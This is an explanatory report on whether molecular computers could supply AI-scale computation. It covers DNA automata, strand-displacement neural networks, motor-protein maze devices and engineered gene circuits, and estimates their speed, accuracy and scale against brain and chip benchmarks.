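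The Weizmann Institute's *A Trillion Computers In A Drop Of Water* reported that a trillion of the automata from 2001 could work in a tenth of a millilitre. Together they performed a billion operations per second, with over 99.8% accuracy per operation, using less than a billionth of a watt. Each automaton therefore averaged one operation about every 17 minutes.

The 2001 machine used ligase to attach a rule molecule to the input at every step, which consumed the rule molecule and two ATP molecules. In *DNA molecule provides a computing machine with both data and fuel*, Benenson, Adar and colleagues (2003) found that FokI could cut the input when the rule molecule was only loosely attached. This let them leave out ligase and ATP, since breaking the input's backbone released enough energy to drive the computation. The rule molecules came off unchanged and could be reused. In one test, a single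 type of rule molecule performed an average of 54 steps.

The new machine took 20 seconds per step at its fastest, 50 times as fast as before. It released about 34 kT of energy per step, roughly 50 times the Landauer limit. This is impressively little, but it doesn't include the energy used to make the input DNA, which the machine destroys as it reads.

### The origin of "330 trillion operations a second"

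In a separate test, Benenson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to maximize total operations in a given volume. Each automaton took about 45 seconds per step, but each microlitre held about 3 × 10^12 automata, which together performed 6.6 × 10^10 operations per second. Guinness World Records' *Smallest biological computing device* gives the same rate per microlitre.

The Weizmann Institute's *Tiny Computing Machine Fueled by DNA* scaled it up to a 5-millilitre spoonful:

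6.6 × 10^10 per microlitre × 5,000 microlitres = 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second.

This is the source of the "330 trillion" figure. A typical reaction had a volume of only 10 microlitres, a five-hundredth of a spoonful, and at the measured rate would perform 660 billion operations per second. The press release said that a spoonful "can contain" 15,000 trillion computers, so the figure was clearly their combined total. But *Computer Made from DNA and Enzymes* (Lovgren, 2003), a news report, described a single computer more than 100,000 times as fast as the fastest PC.

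The figure is also an initial rate. The input in that test had only seven symbols, so at 45 seconds per symbol each automaton would finish in a little over five minutes. A full spoonful would perform about 10^17 operations before it ran out of input. Even if each operation were as useful as a FLOP, reaching the training line of 10^26 would take a billion spoonfuls, or five million litres.

The press release gave an accuracy of 99.9% per step. Benenson and colleagues measured 99.5% on the gel in the high-volume test, and only 95% for a four-symbol input in another test. They thought the true accuracy was higher, because some apparent errors were probably harmless by-products, and a different method gave at least 99.9% on average for long inputs. An accuracy of 99.9% per step is good enough for the 12-symbol strings they tested, since about 99% of the molecules would finish correctly, but errors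 would build up over much longer strings.

### Is a spoonful comparable to a brain?

Taken at face value, 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second is about three times Moravec's estimate for the brain and a third of Carlsmith's central guess. It is about a thirtieth of Ray Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 in *The Singularity Is Near*.

But each operation does only about as much work as a single logic gate: the automaton combines one of two states with one of two symbols to get one of two new states. Reaching Carlsmith's threshold with gates takes roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, which would require 300 to 3,000 spoonfuls, a manageable 1.5 to 15 litres. The automata would need fresh input DNA every five minutes, or roughly 100 grams to a kilogram a day, which is a lot of synthetic DNA but not an absurd amount.

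The main difficulty is that the molecules don't work together. In the test behind the 330 trillion figure, every input molecule was a copy of the same seven-symbol string, and every automaton followed the same program. A spoonful of this mixture would produce the same yes-or-no answer 15,000 trillion times, when only one is needed. A silicon circuit handling one symbol per nanosecond could produce that answer in seven nanoseconds.

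The Weizmann Institute's *Biological Nanocomputers* notes that the inputs could in principle all be different. The spoonful would then answer a vast number of separate questions, but no automaton could use another's result. Performing a FLOP requires gates that feed into one another, so these automata couldn't combine to perform even one. Adleman's experiment had a similar limitation. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* describes each of his DNA molecules as a separate processor, and a strand representing one route didn't affect the strands for other routes.

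Longer programs would not fix this, because a finite automaton has so little memory. Two states store one bit, which is enough to determine whether a string contains an even number of *a*'s, but not to count them. *Biomolecular computers with multiple restriction enzymes* states that an enzyme like FokI allows at most three states, and proposes using several enzymes to reach nine, enough to control a simple vending machine. But nine states hold only a little over three bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of states required. An automaton with 100 bits of memory would need about 10^30 states, with rule molecules for each.

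In *Molecular Computing Machines*, Benenson and Shapiro found it hard to believe that molecular computers would ever outperform electronic ones. They suggested using them to search large collections of DNA for a particular pattern without sequencing every molecule first. Separate processors suit that task because each molecule either contains the pattern or doesn't. Shapiro's group later built an automaton that took RNA as input and released a DNA strand designed to act as a drug. According to *DNA droplets for intelligent and dynamical artificial cells*, other researchers turned to circuits of many interacting DNA strands. Some of these circuits use strand displacement, in which one strand pushes another off a shared partner and the released strand can trigger the next reaction.

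## DNA circuits that work as neural networks

The molecules in a strand displacement circuit can pass results from one gate to the next, unlike Adleman's strands and the Weizmann automata. Since 2011 researchers have used these circuits to build small neural networks, in which chemical reactions multiply inputs by weights, add the products and compare the totals.

### How one strand pushes off another

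Suppose strand B is paired with part of a longer strand, leaving a few of the longer strand's bases exposed. Chemists call this exposed stretch a toehold. Strand A matches both the toehold and the stretch that B covers, so it can attach at the toehold and then replace B one base at a time until B drops off. B can then do the same at another gate.

The length of the toehold controls the speed of the reaction. A short toehold holds strand A weakly, so A often falls off before it can replace B. Adding two bases can make the reaction roughly 100 times faster.

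Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built logic circuits from a version they called the seesaw gate. *Scaling Up Digital Circuit Computation with DNA Strand Displacement Cascades* (Qian and Winfree, 2011) explains that the exchange can run in both directions. A third strand, the fuel, can also push A off the gate, and A can then release another B, so a small amount of input can produce a large amount of output. Qian and Winfree also added threshold molecules with longer toeholds, which quickly absorb the input, so output appears only if there is more input than these molecules can absorb.

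The amount of threshold determines what the gate computes. Qian and Winfree treated a concentration of up to 0.2 times a standard amount as a 0, and 0.8 times or more as a 1. The gate first adds its two inputs. With a threshold of 0.6, a single 1 is enough to produce output, so the gate computes OR. Raising the threshold to 1.2 makes the same molecules compute AND, because both inputs then have to be 1.

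Their largest circuit used 130 strands to find the square root of a four-bit number (a whole number from 0 to 15). The circuits were slow. When they tested a single amplifying gate, they took the reading after about three hours, and each extra layer of gates added a delay.

### A memory with four neurons

In the same year, Qian, Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck used these gates to build a network of four artificial neurons, with weights calculated beforehand on a computer. Caltech describes the network as a memory that stores four patterns and, when given an incomplete pattern, recalls the most similar one.

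The researchers demonstrated the network with a guessing game. A player thought of one of four scientists and answered up to four yes-or-no questions by adding DNA strands to the tube. Fluorescent signals then identified the scientist. Each question could be answered yes or no, or left unanswered, which allows 3^4 = 81 combinations. According to Foresight Institute's *A four artificial neuron network from 112 DNA strands*, the researchers tried 27 of these and the network responded correctly every time.

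The Kurzweil Library's *Artificial neural network created from DNA* reports that the researchers thought the network was slow and would not easily scale to the brain's 100 billion neurons. They didn't present it as the start of an artificial brain. Every neuron in this kind of memory connects to every other, and Kevin Cherry, who later worked with Qian, thought that even patterns of more than four bits would be very difficult.

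### Recognising handwritten digits

In *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks*, Cherry and Qian (2018) switched to a simpler kind of network, called winner-take-all. The network compares an input with several stored patterns and reports the closest match. The paper illustrates this with the letters L and T drawn on a nine-pixel grid. An L with one pixel missing still shares four dark pixels with the stored L but only two with the stored T. These counts are the weighted sums, so L wins.

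The chemistry has four main steps:

1. Each dark pixel in the input is a strand, which releases product strands from the weight molecules made for that pixel. Fuel lets the input strand repeat this until those weight molecules run out, so the amount of product equals the amount of weight molecule in the tube.
2. Other gates convert all the products for one stored pattern into a single kind of strand. The concentration of that strand is the weighted sum.
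3. "Annihilator" molecules bind one strand from each of two competing sums and turn both into waste. The smaller sum runs out first.
4. The strands that remain slowly release a fixed amount of output, which produces a fluorescent signal.

The third step must be nearly complete before the fourth makes much progress, so Cherry and Qian gave the annihilators longer toeholds. If two sums are very close, or both are large, some of the losing strands escape annihilation and also produce output.

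Cherry and Qian tested the method on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reduced to 100 pixels with exactly 20 dark ones. A computer set the weights by averaging 100 examples of each digit and keeping the 20 strongest pixels. The first large network distinguished 6s from 7s and correctly identified all 36 test images. But they had chosen those images from the 90% that they expected to be clear enough for the network to classify. Another 8% were borderline, and the network could not classify the last 2% correctly even in theory.

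The next network recognized the digits 1 to 9. Comparing nine sums in pairs would have required 36 kinds of annihilator, so Cherry and Qian arranged the digits in a three-by-three grid. One set of comparisons picked the row and another picked the column, and together these required only six kinds of annihilator. The network had 120 weights, and each test used 225 kinds of molecule. They read the results at least 24 hours after adding the input, and all 99 tests gave the right answer.

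This is a poor guide to how well the network would do on random digits. The weights could correctly classify only 47% of the MNIST images even in theory, and only 48% of those were clear enough for the chemistry to be reliable. Its accuracy on a random digit would therefore probably be between 23% and 47%, compared with 11% for guessing.

The pixels also have no positions in the liquid, where they are 100 kinds of strand. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, acknowledges that the network does badly on shifted or rotated digits. He adds that this matters less for medical tests, because the mixture of molecules in a blood sample has no shape.

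Other researchers have added convolution to DNA networks, which means the network applies the same small set of weights to many parts of an image. The review *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* mentions a DNA network of this type that sorted 144-bit inputs into 32 categories. Cherry notes that the network worked in several separate steps.

### Learning in the test tube

An electronic computer did the learning for all of these networks. Some earlier methods trained DNA directly, but they could require a lot of laboratory work. Cherry describes a 2018 method that obtained the weights through repeated rounds of pairing, purifying and copying strands.

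In September 2025 Cherry and Qian published a DNA neural network that learns from examples inside the test tube. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* compares the network's connections to wires that start switched off. Each training example combines DNA strands for a digit's dark pixels with a label for the digit. *DNA Circuits That Learn* (Huang and Noh, 2025) explains that these release "activator" strands specific to that digit, which switch on the corresponding weights. A pixel that is dark in many examples of a 6 should build up more activator and so gain a larger weight for 6. The network stores what it has learned as concentrations of DNA.

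This resembles the averaging that the computer did in 2018. It is much simpler than training a language model, which involves measuring the error in each output and working backwards to adjust every weight that contributed to it.

Cherry trained networks on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. Cherry and Qian (2025) emphasise in their conference abstract, *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks*, that the same set of molecules can learn different sets of patterns. This is an advance over the 2018 network, in which the experimenters had to set every weight themselves.

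The system's accuracy was modest, at 53% to 81% depending on the digit, according to *A profile in courage*, a LessWrong post about the research. If those figures are for choosing between two digits, 53% is barely better than chance. The post also estimates that the system used about 1,200 kinds of DNA strand. With so many in one tube, unwanted reactions were a constant problem, and fixing one fault tended to cause another elsewhere. Cherry and Qian abandoned their first design after three years, and the whole project took seven years.

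### Making the circuits reusable and faster

Most strand displacement circuits work only once, because the reactions use up their gates and fuel. Huang and Noh list this among the main limits of the learning network.

Tianqi Song and Qian used heat to get around this in other DNA circuits. Caltech's *Heat-Rechargeable Design Powers Nanoscale Molecular Machines* (2025) compares their gates to compressed springs. In each gate, one strand blocks two others from pairing. An input strand removes the block, and the pairing releases energy that drives the computation. Heating the tube separates the strands, and as it cools they fold back into the blocked arrangement before they can form their most stable pairs.

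Song and Qian used this to reset both a logic circuit and a neural network. Lara Translate's news summary *DNA circuits store data* reports at least 16 rounds of computation in a system with more than 200 kinds of molecule. The only waste is the remains of the old inputs, which would presumably build up in a closed tube. Resetting doesn't shorten any single run.

Freezing can make DNA neural networks run much faster. *Accelerating DNA computing via freeze-thaw cycling* describes a convolutional network for eight digits that took about 36 hours at 25°C. With three freeze-thaw cycles and a change of salt, it took under 20 minutes, making it more than 100 times as fast. Freezing probably helps because growing ice pushes the DNA into the remaining liquid, where the strands meet more often.

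DNA circuits can also use enzymes. Some DNA polymerases push a strand aside as they copy the one beneath it, so a gate can consist of a single strand. This leaves fewer ways for molecules to react by mistake. A 2019 circuit of this type calculated four-bit square roots faster and with fewer strands than the 2011 version. *Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* describes networks that combine three enzymes: a polymerase to make signal strands, a nickase to cut one strand of a pair, and an exonuclease to break strands down. Removing old signals should help such a network respond to new ones, but the network needs a steady supply of raw material.

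Other researchers are trying to build general-purpose DNA circuits. In 2023 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported DNA gate arrays, which resemble electronic chips that can be rewired after manufacture. One array had 24 gates, and different sets of wiring strands could connect them into more than 100 billion circuits. The team linked three arrays to solve quadratic equations, using 30 gates and about 500 strands. They controlled the order of the steps by passing signals through pieces of folded DNA, known as DNA origami. Thirty gates is a large number for a DNA circuit, but a circuit needs far more to perform a single floating-point operation (FLOP).

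### How much arithmetic a tube can do

Cherry and Qian's nine-digit network has 120 weights. Allowing one multiplication and one addition for each, a run takes 240 arithmetic operations. The network finishes its six weighted sums in about 24 hours, so its speed is

6 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^-5 weighted sums per second,

or about 0.0028 arithmetic operations per second. The table compares this with two more favourable cases. The second row assumes that freezing would let the nine-digit network finish in 20 minutes, about the time the eight-digit one took. The third assumes that the learning network has 200 connections, one for each pixel and digit, and takes an hour to classify an image, which fits Huang and Noh's description of reactions lasting minutes to hours.

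| Network | Time per run | Operations per second | Copies needed for 10^15 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine digits (2018) | 24 hours | 0.0028 | 3.6 × 10^17 |
| Nine digits, with freezing | 20 minutes | 0.2 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Learning network (2025) | 1 hour | 0.11 | 9 × 10^15 |

If each copy filled one microlitre, the first row would require about a third of a cubic kilometre of liquid, and the second would require five million cubic metres, or about 2,000 Olympic swimming pools. Both figures assume that a rough chemical multiplication counts as a full FLOP, which favours the DNA circuits.

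A larger tube would not make the network faster. Strands react when they meet, and how often they meet depends on their concentration, which stays the same if the volume and the amount of DNA increase together. In the network for 6s and 7s, each input strand had a concentration of 5 nanomolar, or about 3 billion copies per microlitre. Cherry gives the rate of the fast annihilator reaction as 2 × 10^6 per molar per second. The weight reactions should be about 100 times slower, so a typical weight molecule would wait

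1 ÷ (2 × 10^4 × 5 × 10^-9) = 10,000 seconds,

or nearly three hours, to react with an input. Higher concentrations would shorten the wait, but they would also speed up the unwanted reactions.

A larger volume contains more copies of each strand, which reduces random variation. But one microlitre already contains about 2 billion of the molecules that represent even a fairly small weight, so chance alone would change the weight's value by only about 0.002%. Preparation errors matter far more. At one point, liquid evaporated unevenly from Cherry and Qian's stored samples, which made the concentrations badly wrong.

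The extra copies also do not perform extra arithmetic. A 5-millilitre spoonful of the mixture for 6s and 7s would contain about 6 × 10^14 weight molecules, but together they represent only 40 weights. Counting each molecule as an operation, as the "330 trillion" figure did for DNA automata, would overstate the amount of computation. Dividing the spoonful into 5,000 separate drops would be more useful, since each drop could classify a different image.

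A larger network needs more kinds of molecule, and the concentration a solution can reach limits how many kinds fit. Suppose a single tube had to hold 10^14 weights, one for each of the brain's synapses on Moravec's count. With 3 billion copies of each weight, a microlitre would need 3 × 10^23 weight molecules, about 9,000 times the number of water molecules it can hold. A thick solution with around 25 grams of DNA per litre would have room for only about 200,000 weights. Using fewer copies of each weight would make room for more weights, but the reactions would slow down in proportion.

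A bigger network could instead spread across many compartments, and Huang and Noh suggest that droplets or other spatial arrangements might help. The compartments would then need a way to exchange DNA strands, which is the wiring problem that mixing everything in one tube was supposed to avoid.

Computing time also grows with the number of layers. At a more favourable concentration of 100 nanomolar, a step at the slower rate would take about eight minutes, so a network with 100 layers would need around 14 hours to produce a single word.

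DNA circuits have grown steadily but not especially fast. In 2011 Caltech quoted Winfree as saying that DNA systems had been doubling in size about every three years. The growth from 130 strands in 2011 to roughly 1,200 in 2025 is one doubling every 4.4 years. Even at Winfree's faster rate, growing from 200 connections to 10^14 would take nearly 120 years.

Reheating would also use a lot of energy. Warming one microlitre of water by 70 degrees takes about 0.3 joules, so a network that did 240 operations between resets would perform about 800 operations per joule. On Carlsmith's central guess, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule.

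### What the researchers want DNA circuits for

Qian and Winfree wrote in 2011 that DNA computing had "evolved away from competing with silicon to embedding control within molecular systems". They wanted circuits that could direct chemical reactions, or measure several molecules in a blood sample and combine the results into a diagnosis. A few hundred strands might be enough for such a diagnosis, and if the sample already contained suitable strands of DNA or RNA, the circuit could use them directly as input.

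Some groups have started to work on DNA neural networks for medical diagnosis. *Breast Tumor Diagnosis Based on Molecular Learning Vector Quantization Neural Networks* describes a DNA network intended to classify tumours. Huang and Noh imagine a clinic training a network on labelled patient samples, then using it to assess later ones. They would still use electronic AI to analyse large groups of patients.

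Qian thinks the coming decades might bring medicines that learn to fight new diseases, and aircraft coatings that detect stress and repair cracks, if others build on the work. *A profile in courage* expresses more doubt, because living cells mostly use other kinds of signal, which are hard to connect to short DNA strands. Enzymes in body fluids can also destroy DNA, and Huang and Noh warn that this could erase what a network has learned.

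## Molecular motors moving through networks of tiny channels

In network-based biocomputation, protein filaments glide along channels in a chip, whereas the molecules in a DNA circuit drift through liquid until they meet. The layout of the channels determines what the filaments compute. Of the proposals, this one combines biology and nanotechnology most directly, because researchers make the channels with chipmaking tools and then fill them with proteins from sources such as rabbit muscle and pig brain.

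The filaments are either microtubules or thinner filaments of the protein actin. Inside a cell, motor proteins walk along these filaments. On the chip, researchers fix the motors to the channel floor, so the motors push the filaments along instead. The motor myosin moves actin at 5 to 10 micrometres per second, while the motor kinesin moves microtubules at 0.5 to 1. The channels are at most 250 nanometres wide, which helps stop a filament from turning round. The channels are open at the top so that ATP from the surrounding fluid can reach the motors. The chip needs no pump or voltage to drive the filaments.

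### How a maze adds numbers

The usual test is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a set add up to a chosen target. Surendiran, Ušaj and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with the set {2, 3} in *Error-rate reduction in network-based biocomputation*. The possible totals are 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the answer is yes for a target of 5 and no for a target of 4.

The maze is a grid with columns numbered from 0, and a filament's column is its running total. Each filament enters at the top of column 0 and moves down, either straight or diagonally. Moving diagonally takes it one column to the right with every row. The maze has two kinds of junction. At a split junction, about half of the filaments go straight down and half go diagonally. At a pass junction, two paths cross and each filament should continue in the same direction.

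The first row is a split, followed by one row of pass junctions. A filament that goes diagonally at the split therefore moves two columns to the right before the next split, and this adds 2 to its total. Two rows of pass junctions follow the second split, so going diagonally there adds 3.

| First split | Second split | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0 |
| Diagonal | Straight | 2 |
| Straight | Diagonal | 3 |
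| Diagonal | Diagonal | 5 |

Researchers test whether a total is possible by checking if filaments come out at the exit with that number. Wrong turns at pass junctions can give false answers. If a filament that should be adding 2 turns straight down after one row, it will be in column 1 and will leave by exit 1 or exit 4.

### The 2016 demonstration

Nicolau, Lard and colleagues (2016), in *Parallel computation with molecular-motor-propelled agents in nanofabricated networks*, built a maze to find the totals of all subsets of {2, 5, 9}. Eight of its 17 exits were correct. They ran 2,251 actin filaments through one device in 26 minutes and 179 microtubules through another in three hours. Both devices found all eight totals, and significantly more filaments left by correct exits than by wrong ones. The microtubule device did somewhat worse than it should have because something partly blocked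 the way to exit 11 and some microtubules landed in the middle of the maze.

At pass junctions, 2.1% of actin filaments and 0.3% of microtubules took a wrong turn. A filament in this maze crosses about 13 pass junctions, so roughly 76% of the actin filaments and 96% of the microtubules would get through without an error.

Across all 16 rows of junctions, filaments in the actin device made about 23 crossings per second. Microtubules in the other device made about one every four seconds.

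Nicolau and colleagues estimated that each operation, meaning one filament moving from one junction to the next, used 2 to 5 × 10^-14 joules. They estimated that the most advanced electronic computers used 3 to 6 × 10^-10 joules per operation, at least 6,000 times as much. Lund University said in its announcement, *Using nanotechnology to create parallel computers*, that a step took less than 1% of the energy a transistor needs. That seems to be a mix-up, because Nicolau and colleagues compared their device with whole computers, in which a single operation involves many transistors.

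The energy gap has also narrowed since then. If Nvidia's B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts, each of its 4-bit operations at full speed uses about 10^-13 joules, only two to six times as much as a filament's step. Multiplying two numbers, even at low precision, also involves much more computation than moving a filament one place down a grid.

### Comparison with an ordinary computer

Lund University claimed that the time to solve a problem with N numbers would grow as N^2, compared with 2^N on a computer that tries subsets one at a time. For N = 30, N^2 is 900 and 2^N is about a billion. But the N^2 figure applies only after the filaments are in the device, and only if the numbers in the set are fairly evenly spaced.

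In a letter that year titled "New biological device not faster than regular computer", J. Einarsson objected that computers don't need to try every subset. They can use dynamic programming, which keeps a list of the totals reached so far. For {2, 5, 9}, the list starts with 0. Including the 2 gives 0 and 2, including the 5 gives 0, 2, 5 and 7, and including the 9 gives all eight answers. *Fast Low-Space Algorithms for Subset Sum* (Jin, Vyas and Williams, 2021) traces this method to 1957 and gives its running time as proportional to how many numbers there are times the target. Here that is at most 3 × 16, or 48 steps, which a chip can finish in well under a microsecond.

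Nicolau, Lard and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Einarsson*, answered that they had deliberately compared brute force with brute force. Dynamic programming for subset sums is specific to that problem, while a network could in principle represent many other problems. They also said they had never meant the device to solve the problem in record time.

This is a fair defence of the general idea, but the maze has the same weakness as dynamic programming. Both need a separate place for every possible running total, so both become impractical when the numbers are large. For a set of 30 numbers of about a billion each, the maze would need 3 × 10^10 rows. With junctions 8 micrometres apart, as in the actin device, it would be 240 kilometres long, and an actin filament would take over 700 years to reach the exit. An ordinary computer could try all 2^30 subsets in seconds or minutes.

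### What a useful device would need

Zhu, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Physical requirements for scaling up network-based biocomputation*, worked out what this approach would need to compete with electronics. A filament passes about one junction per second, while a chip's clock ticks about a billion times, so around a billion filaments would have to work at once. They would weigh only tens of nanograms, but giving each its own channel would make the network metres across. Swimming bacteria, which some researchers have suggested using instead, would need a network kilometres across. Filaments can share channels, but then fewer can move at the same time. Shorter, faster filaments would help because they could use a smaller network and get through it sooner.

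Errors limit how many junctions a path can have. Zhu and colleagues required at least half of the filaments to reach the end without a wrong turn. This allows an error rate of about 1.25% per junction for a path with 50 junctions, but only 0.06% for one with 1,000. By this standard, the 2016 actin device could have had up to 32 junctions per path and the microtubule device up to 230. Adding filaments makes up for errors only to a point, because at a 1% error rate only one filament in about 23,000 would get through 1,000 junctions correctly.

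Filaments that take wrong turns at junctions also reach the exits, so researchers need to count enough filaments to tell correct exits from wrong ones. *Solving the subset sum problem with a nonideal biological computer* (2021) presents a statistical method for calculating how small junction errors affect these counts.

The network's area is another problem. If every possible solution has its own exit, each additional variable doubles the width. Zhu and colleagues suggest that filaments could pick up chemical tags at certain junctions to record their route. All the filaments could then leave by the same exit, and the network would grow only in proportion to the number of variables. Tagging errors would also have to be rare. With 100 variables, an error rate of 2.3% per tag would leave only about one filament in ten correctly tagged.

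The results also have to be read, which the early experiments did with a microscope that at high magnification shows an area only about 0.35 millimetres across. Electrical sensors at the exits could count filaments over a larger area. Reading tags is harder, because distinguishing a billion routes takes at least 30 bits per filament. Zhu and colleagues thought sequencing DNA tags was the most practical option, but this would bring back some of the laboratory work that slowed Adleman's DNA computer.

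Finally, each network solves only one problem. In *Something has to give*, van Delft, Ipolitti and colleagues (2018) describe the network as the physical input to the calculation rather than the computer itself. A new problem needs a new chip, unless engineers can add gates that open and close paths. Researchers have usually drawn the channels with an electron beam, which traces the pattern piece by piece. *Nanolithographic Fabrication Technologies for Network-Based Biocomputation Devices* reports making networks across whole wafers this way, but Zhu and colleagues expected the beam to become a bottleneck for larger devices.

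### Fewer wrong turns

Filaments tend to follow the channel walls, so at a junction the leading tip can hit a corner and go the wrong way. In 2024, Surendiran and colleagues tested 16 junction designs to try to prevent this for actin filaments. They varied the channel width, the alignment of the channels on either side of the crossing, and the shape of a funnel that guides the tip into the correct exit. Narrow channels and wide funnels worked best. The best design had an error rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.1% and 3.8% for two earlier designs.

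They expected this to allow hundreds of pass junctions in a network instead of tens. By the standard of Zhu and colleagues, a single path could have about 77 pass junctions. They thought flat junctions were unlikely to improve much, and that eliminating errors would require bridges or tunnels.

Microtubules are stiffer than actin, and flat junctions work much better for them. In *Practically Error‐Free Junctions Enable Solving Large Instances of Exact Cover Problems*, Christo V R, Meinecke and colleagues (2026) first tested a deliberately poor junction at several widths. The error rate fell from 25.3% in 200-nanometre channels to 0.25% in 100-nanometre channels. They then took the best existing design, which had an error rate of 0.19%, and halved the size of the whole network. They saw no errors in 17,379 crossings, so the true rate is probably below 0.017%.

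At that rate, at least 95% of filaments would cross 298 rows of pass junctions without a wrong turn. However, filaments also come loose from the floor, which now looks like a bigger obstacle to long paths than wrong turns. Christo V R and colleagues measured a loss of 1.3% per junction in 100-nanometre channels, and at that rate only about 2% of filaments would still be attached after 298 rows. In 50-nanometre channels, the loss rose to 4.2% per junction.

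### Larger problems, and how large they really are

Later devices solved a different problem, Exact Cover. The task is to determine whether some of the smaller sets in a list together contain every element of a target set exactly once. Surendiran, Meinecke and colleagues solved examples with up to 1,024 possible combinations in *Solving Exact Cover Instances with Molecular-Motor-Powered Network-Based Biocomputation* (2022). The 2026 devices handled lists of 24 and 25 sets, which have about 16 million and 33 million combinations.

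The maze still works by addition. Each element of the target {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} has its own binary digit, so {5, 6} becomes 110000, {2, 4} becomes 001010 and {1, 3} becomes 000101. These add up to 111111, which means every element appears once. A third kind of junction, the reset junction, sends a filament straight down if the next set contains an element already included in the filament's sum. To keep the network small, Christo V R and colleagues let filaments enter from both ends and looked for where the two groups met.

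Each run took 20 minutes. The device with 25 sets found the one correct solution, and the device with 24 sets, which lacked {5, 6}, correctly found none. Of the 2,667 filaments counted at the exits, 127 had landed in the wrong part of the network, but these errors didn't change the answers.

The figure of 33 million overstates the work done. Of the 25 sets, 21 contain the number 6, so a valid combination can include at most one of those 21. Checking the full list by hand shows that only 41 of the 33 million combinations avoid overlaps, counting the empty one, and the reset junctions block all the others. An ordinary computer could also solve the problem easily. It could record which of the 64 possible groups of elements it can reach and update that record for each of the 25 sets, which would take 1,600 steps.

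The 2026 result is strong evidence that the junctions work, but much weaker evidence that filaments can search a very large space, because the network's design ruled out nearly every combination in advance. Christo V R and colleagues describe their result as going beyond the DNA computer, although that computer did search all of its million possibilities.

### Why the number of filaments grows exponentially

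Without such shortcuts, each additional variable doubles the number of paths, and every path needs at least one filament. In practice the network needs more filaments than paths, because filaments turn at random and take some paths many times before they reach others. Covering a million equally likely paths would take about 14 million filaments on average. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 paths. Even with one filament per path, at 10 nanograms per billion filaments, covering them would take 13 million tonnes of protein. Hartmanis raised a similar objection to DNA computing.

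Nicolau and colleagues accepted that their approach saved time by using more molecular mass. They suggested that filaments could multiply inside the maze if enzymes cut them and the pieces grew back, or that dividing bacteria could replace them. This would avoid a long queue at the entrance, but the new filaments would still need material and space. They also proposed having an electronic computer solve part of the problem first. A better layout can merge or block paths, as in the 2026 devices, but an ordinary computer can usually use the same shortcuts.

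### Search compared with the work of a neural network

A faster search would not supply most of what current AI needs. Each layer of a neural network depends on many results from the previous layer, but filaments travel independently, each carrying only its own running total. Nothing in the maze combines the totals of a thousand filaments and uses the result to direct the next thousand.

Uneven junctions could in principle do multiplication. If 30% of filaments turn at one junction and half of those turn at the next, 15% will have turned at both, which is 0.3 × 0.5. But measuring that share to within about one percentage point would take nearly 1,300 filaments, whereas one small circuit on a chip can calculate the product in about a nanosecond. The shape of the channels would also set the weights, so training would require a new chip for every adjustment, or a very large number of adjustable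 gates.

Size is a problem even if each junction crossing counts as a full operation. Reaching Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second would take about 10^15 moving filaments. If each filament had its own junction, 8 micrometres from the next, the channels would cover 64,000 square metres, or about nine football pitches. The filaments would use only 20 to 50 watts, similar to the brain. But a crossing adds at most 1 to a running total, so one FLOP would take many crossings.

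Zhu and colleagues mention planning and scheduling in AI as possible uses, since these can involve searching through many combinations. A network might serve as an add-on to an electronic AI for such problems. To be worth using, it would have to beat the best search programs on chips, even after counting the time needed to set up each network and read its exits.

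## Engineered living cells as computers

The motor-protein devices use proteins taken out of cells and fixed to a chip. Synthetic biologists instead add genes to a living cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and the cell makes the computer's parts. These gene circuits can store a bit, keep time and compute logical functions, but they are very slow and have few gates.

### How one gene switches another

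A cell starts to use a gene when an enzyme called RNA polymerase binds to a nearby stretch of DNA, the promoter, and copies the gene into RNA. A repressor is a protein that binds to a promoter and blocks the polymerase. If gene A codes for a repressor of gene B, then B is off whenever A is on, so the two genes act as a NOT gate.

A NOR gate needs only one more promoter than a NOT gate. Shin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Programming Escherichia coli to function as a digital display*, placed two promoters in a row in front of a repressor gene. If either is active, the cell makes the repressor, which shuts off the gate's output promoter. The output promoter can serve as an input to another gate.

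Two genes that repress each other can store a bit. Gardner, Cantor and Collins (2000) built such a switch, described in *Construction of a genetic toggle switch in Escherichia coli*. While gene A is on, its protein keeps gene B off, so B makes no protein to repress A. A temporary trigger, such as a chemical that disables A's protein, lets B turn on. B's protein then keeps A off even after the chemical is gone.

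Three genes can act as a clock if they form a ring in which each represses the next. Garfinkel (2000) reported in *Biological Computing* that Michael Elowitz had built such a clock in *E. coli*, with a cycle of about 150 minutes. A good computer chip of the time completed about 7 × 10^12 cycles in 150 minutes. The genetic clock's cycles also varied from 120 to 200 minutes, and the clocks in different bacteria drifted out of step.

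In 2013 a team at Stanford University introduced the transcriptor, which works by editing DNA. Bonnet, Yin and colleagues, in *Amplifying Genetic Logic Gates*, compared it to a transistor: RNA polymerase flows along DNA as electrons flow along a wire. A stretch of DNA called a terminator stops the flow. Enzymes called integrases can cut out the terminator or flip it, which lets the polymerase through. An AND gate can use two terminators in a row, each controlled by a different integrase, so the polymerase gets through only if both integrases are present.

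Bonnet and colleagues built six kinds of gate this way and described them as permanent. Permanent gates are useful for recording that a cell has been exposed to a certain chemical, but a neural network has to reuse its gates for every new input. Stanford Engineering's *biological transistor enables computing within living cells* called the gates the last of three components needed for a biological computer, and acknowledged that they weren't a computer by themselves.

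### Why the circuits stay small

A gene circuit is slow because proteins take time to build up and disappear. Shin and colleagues measured how long 18 of their gates took to get about 63% of the way to a new output level. The times ranged from five minutes to nearly seven hours. At one hour per layer, a neural network with 100 layers would need more than four days to produce a word.

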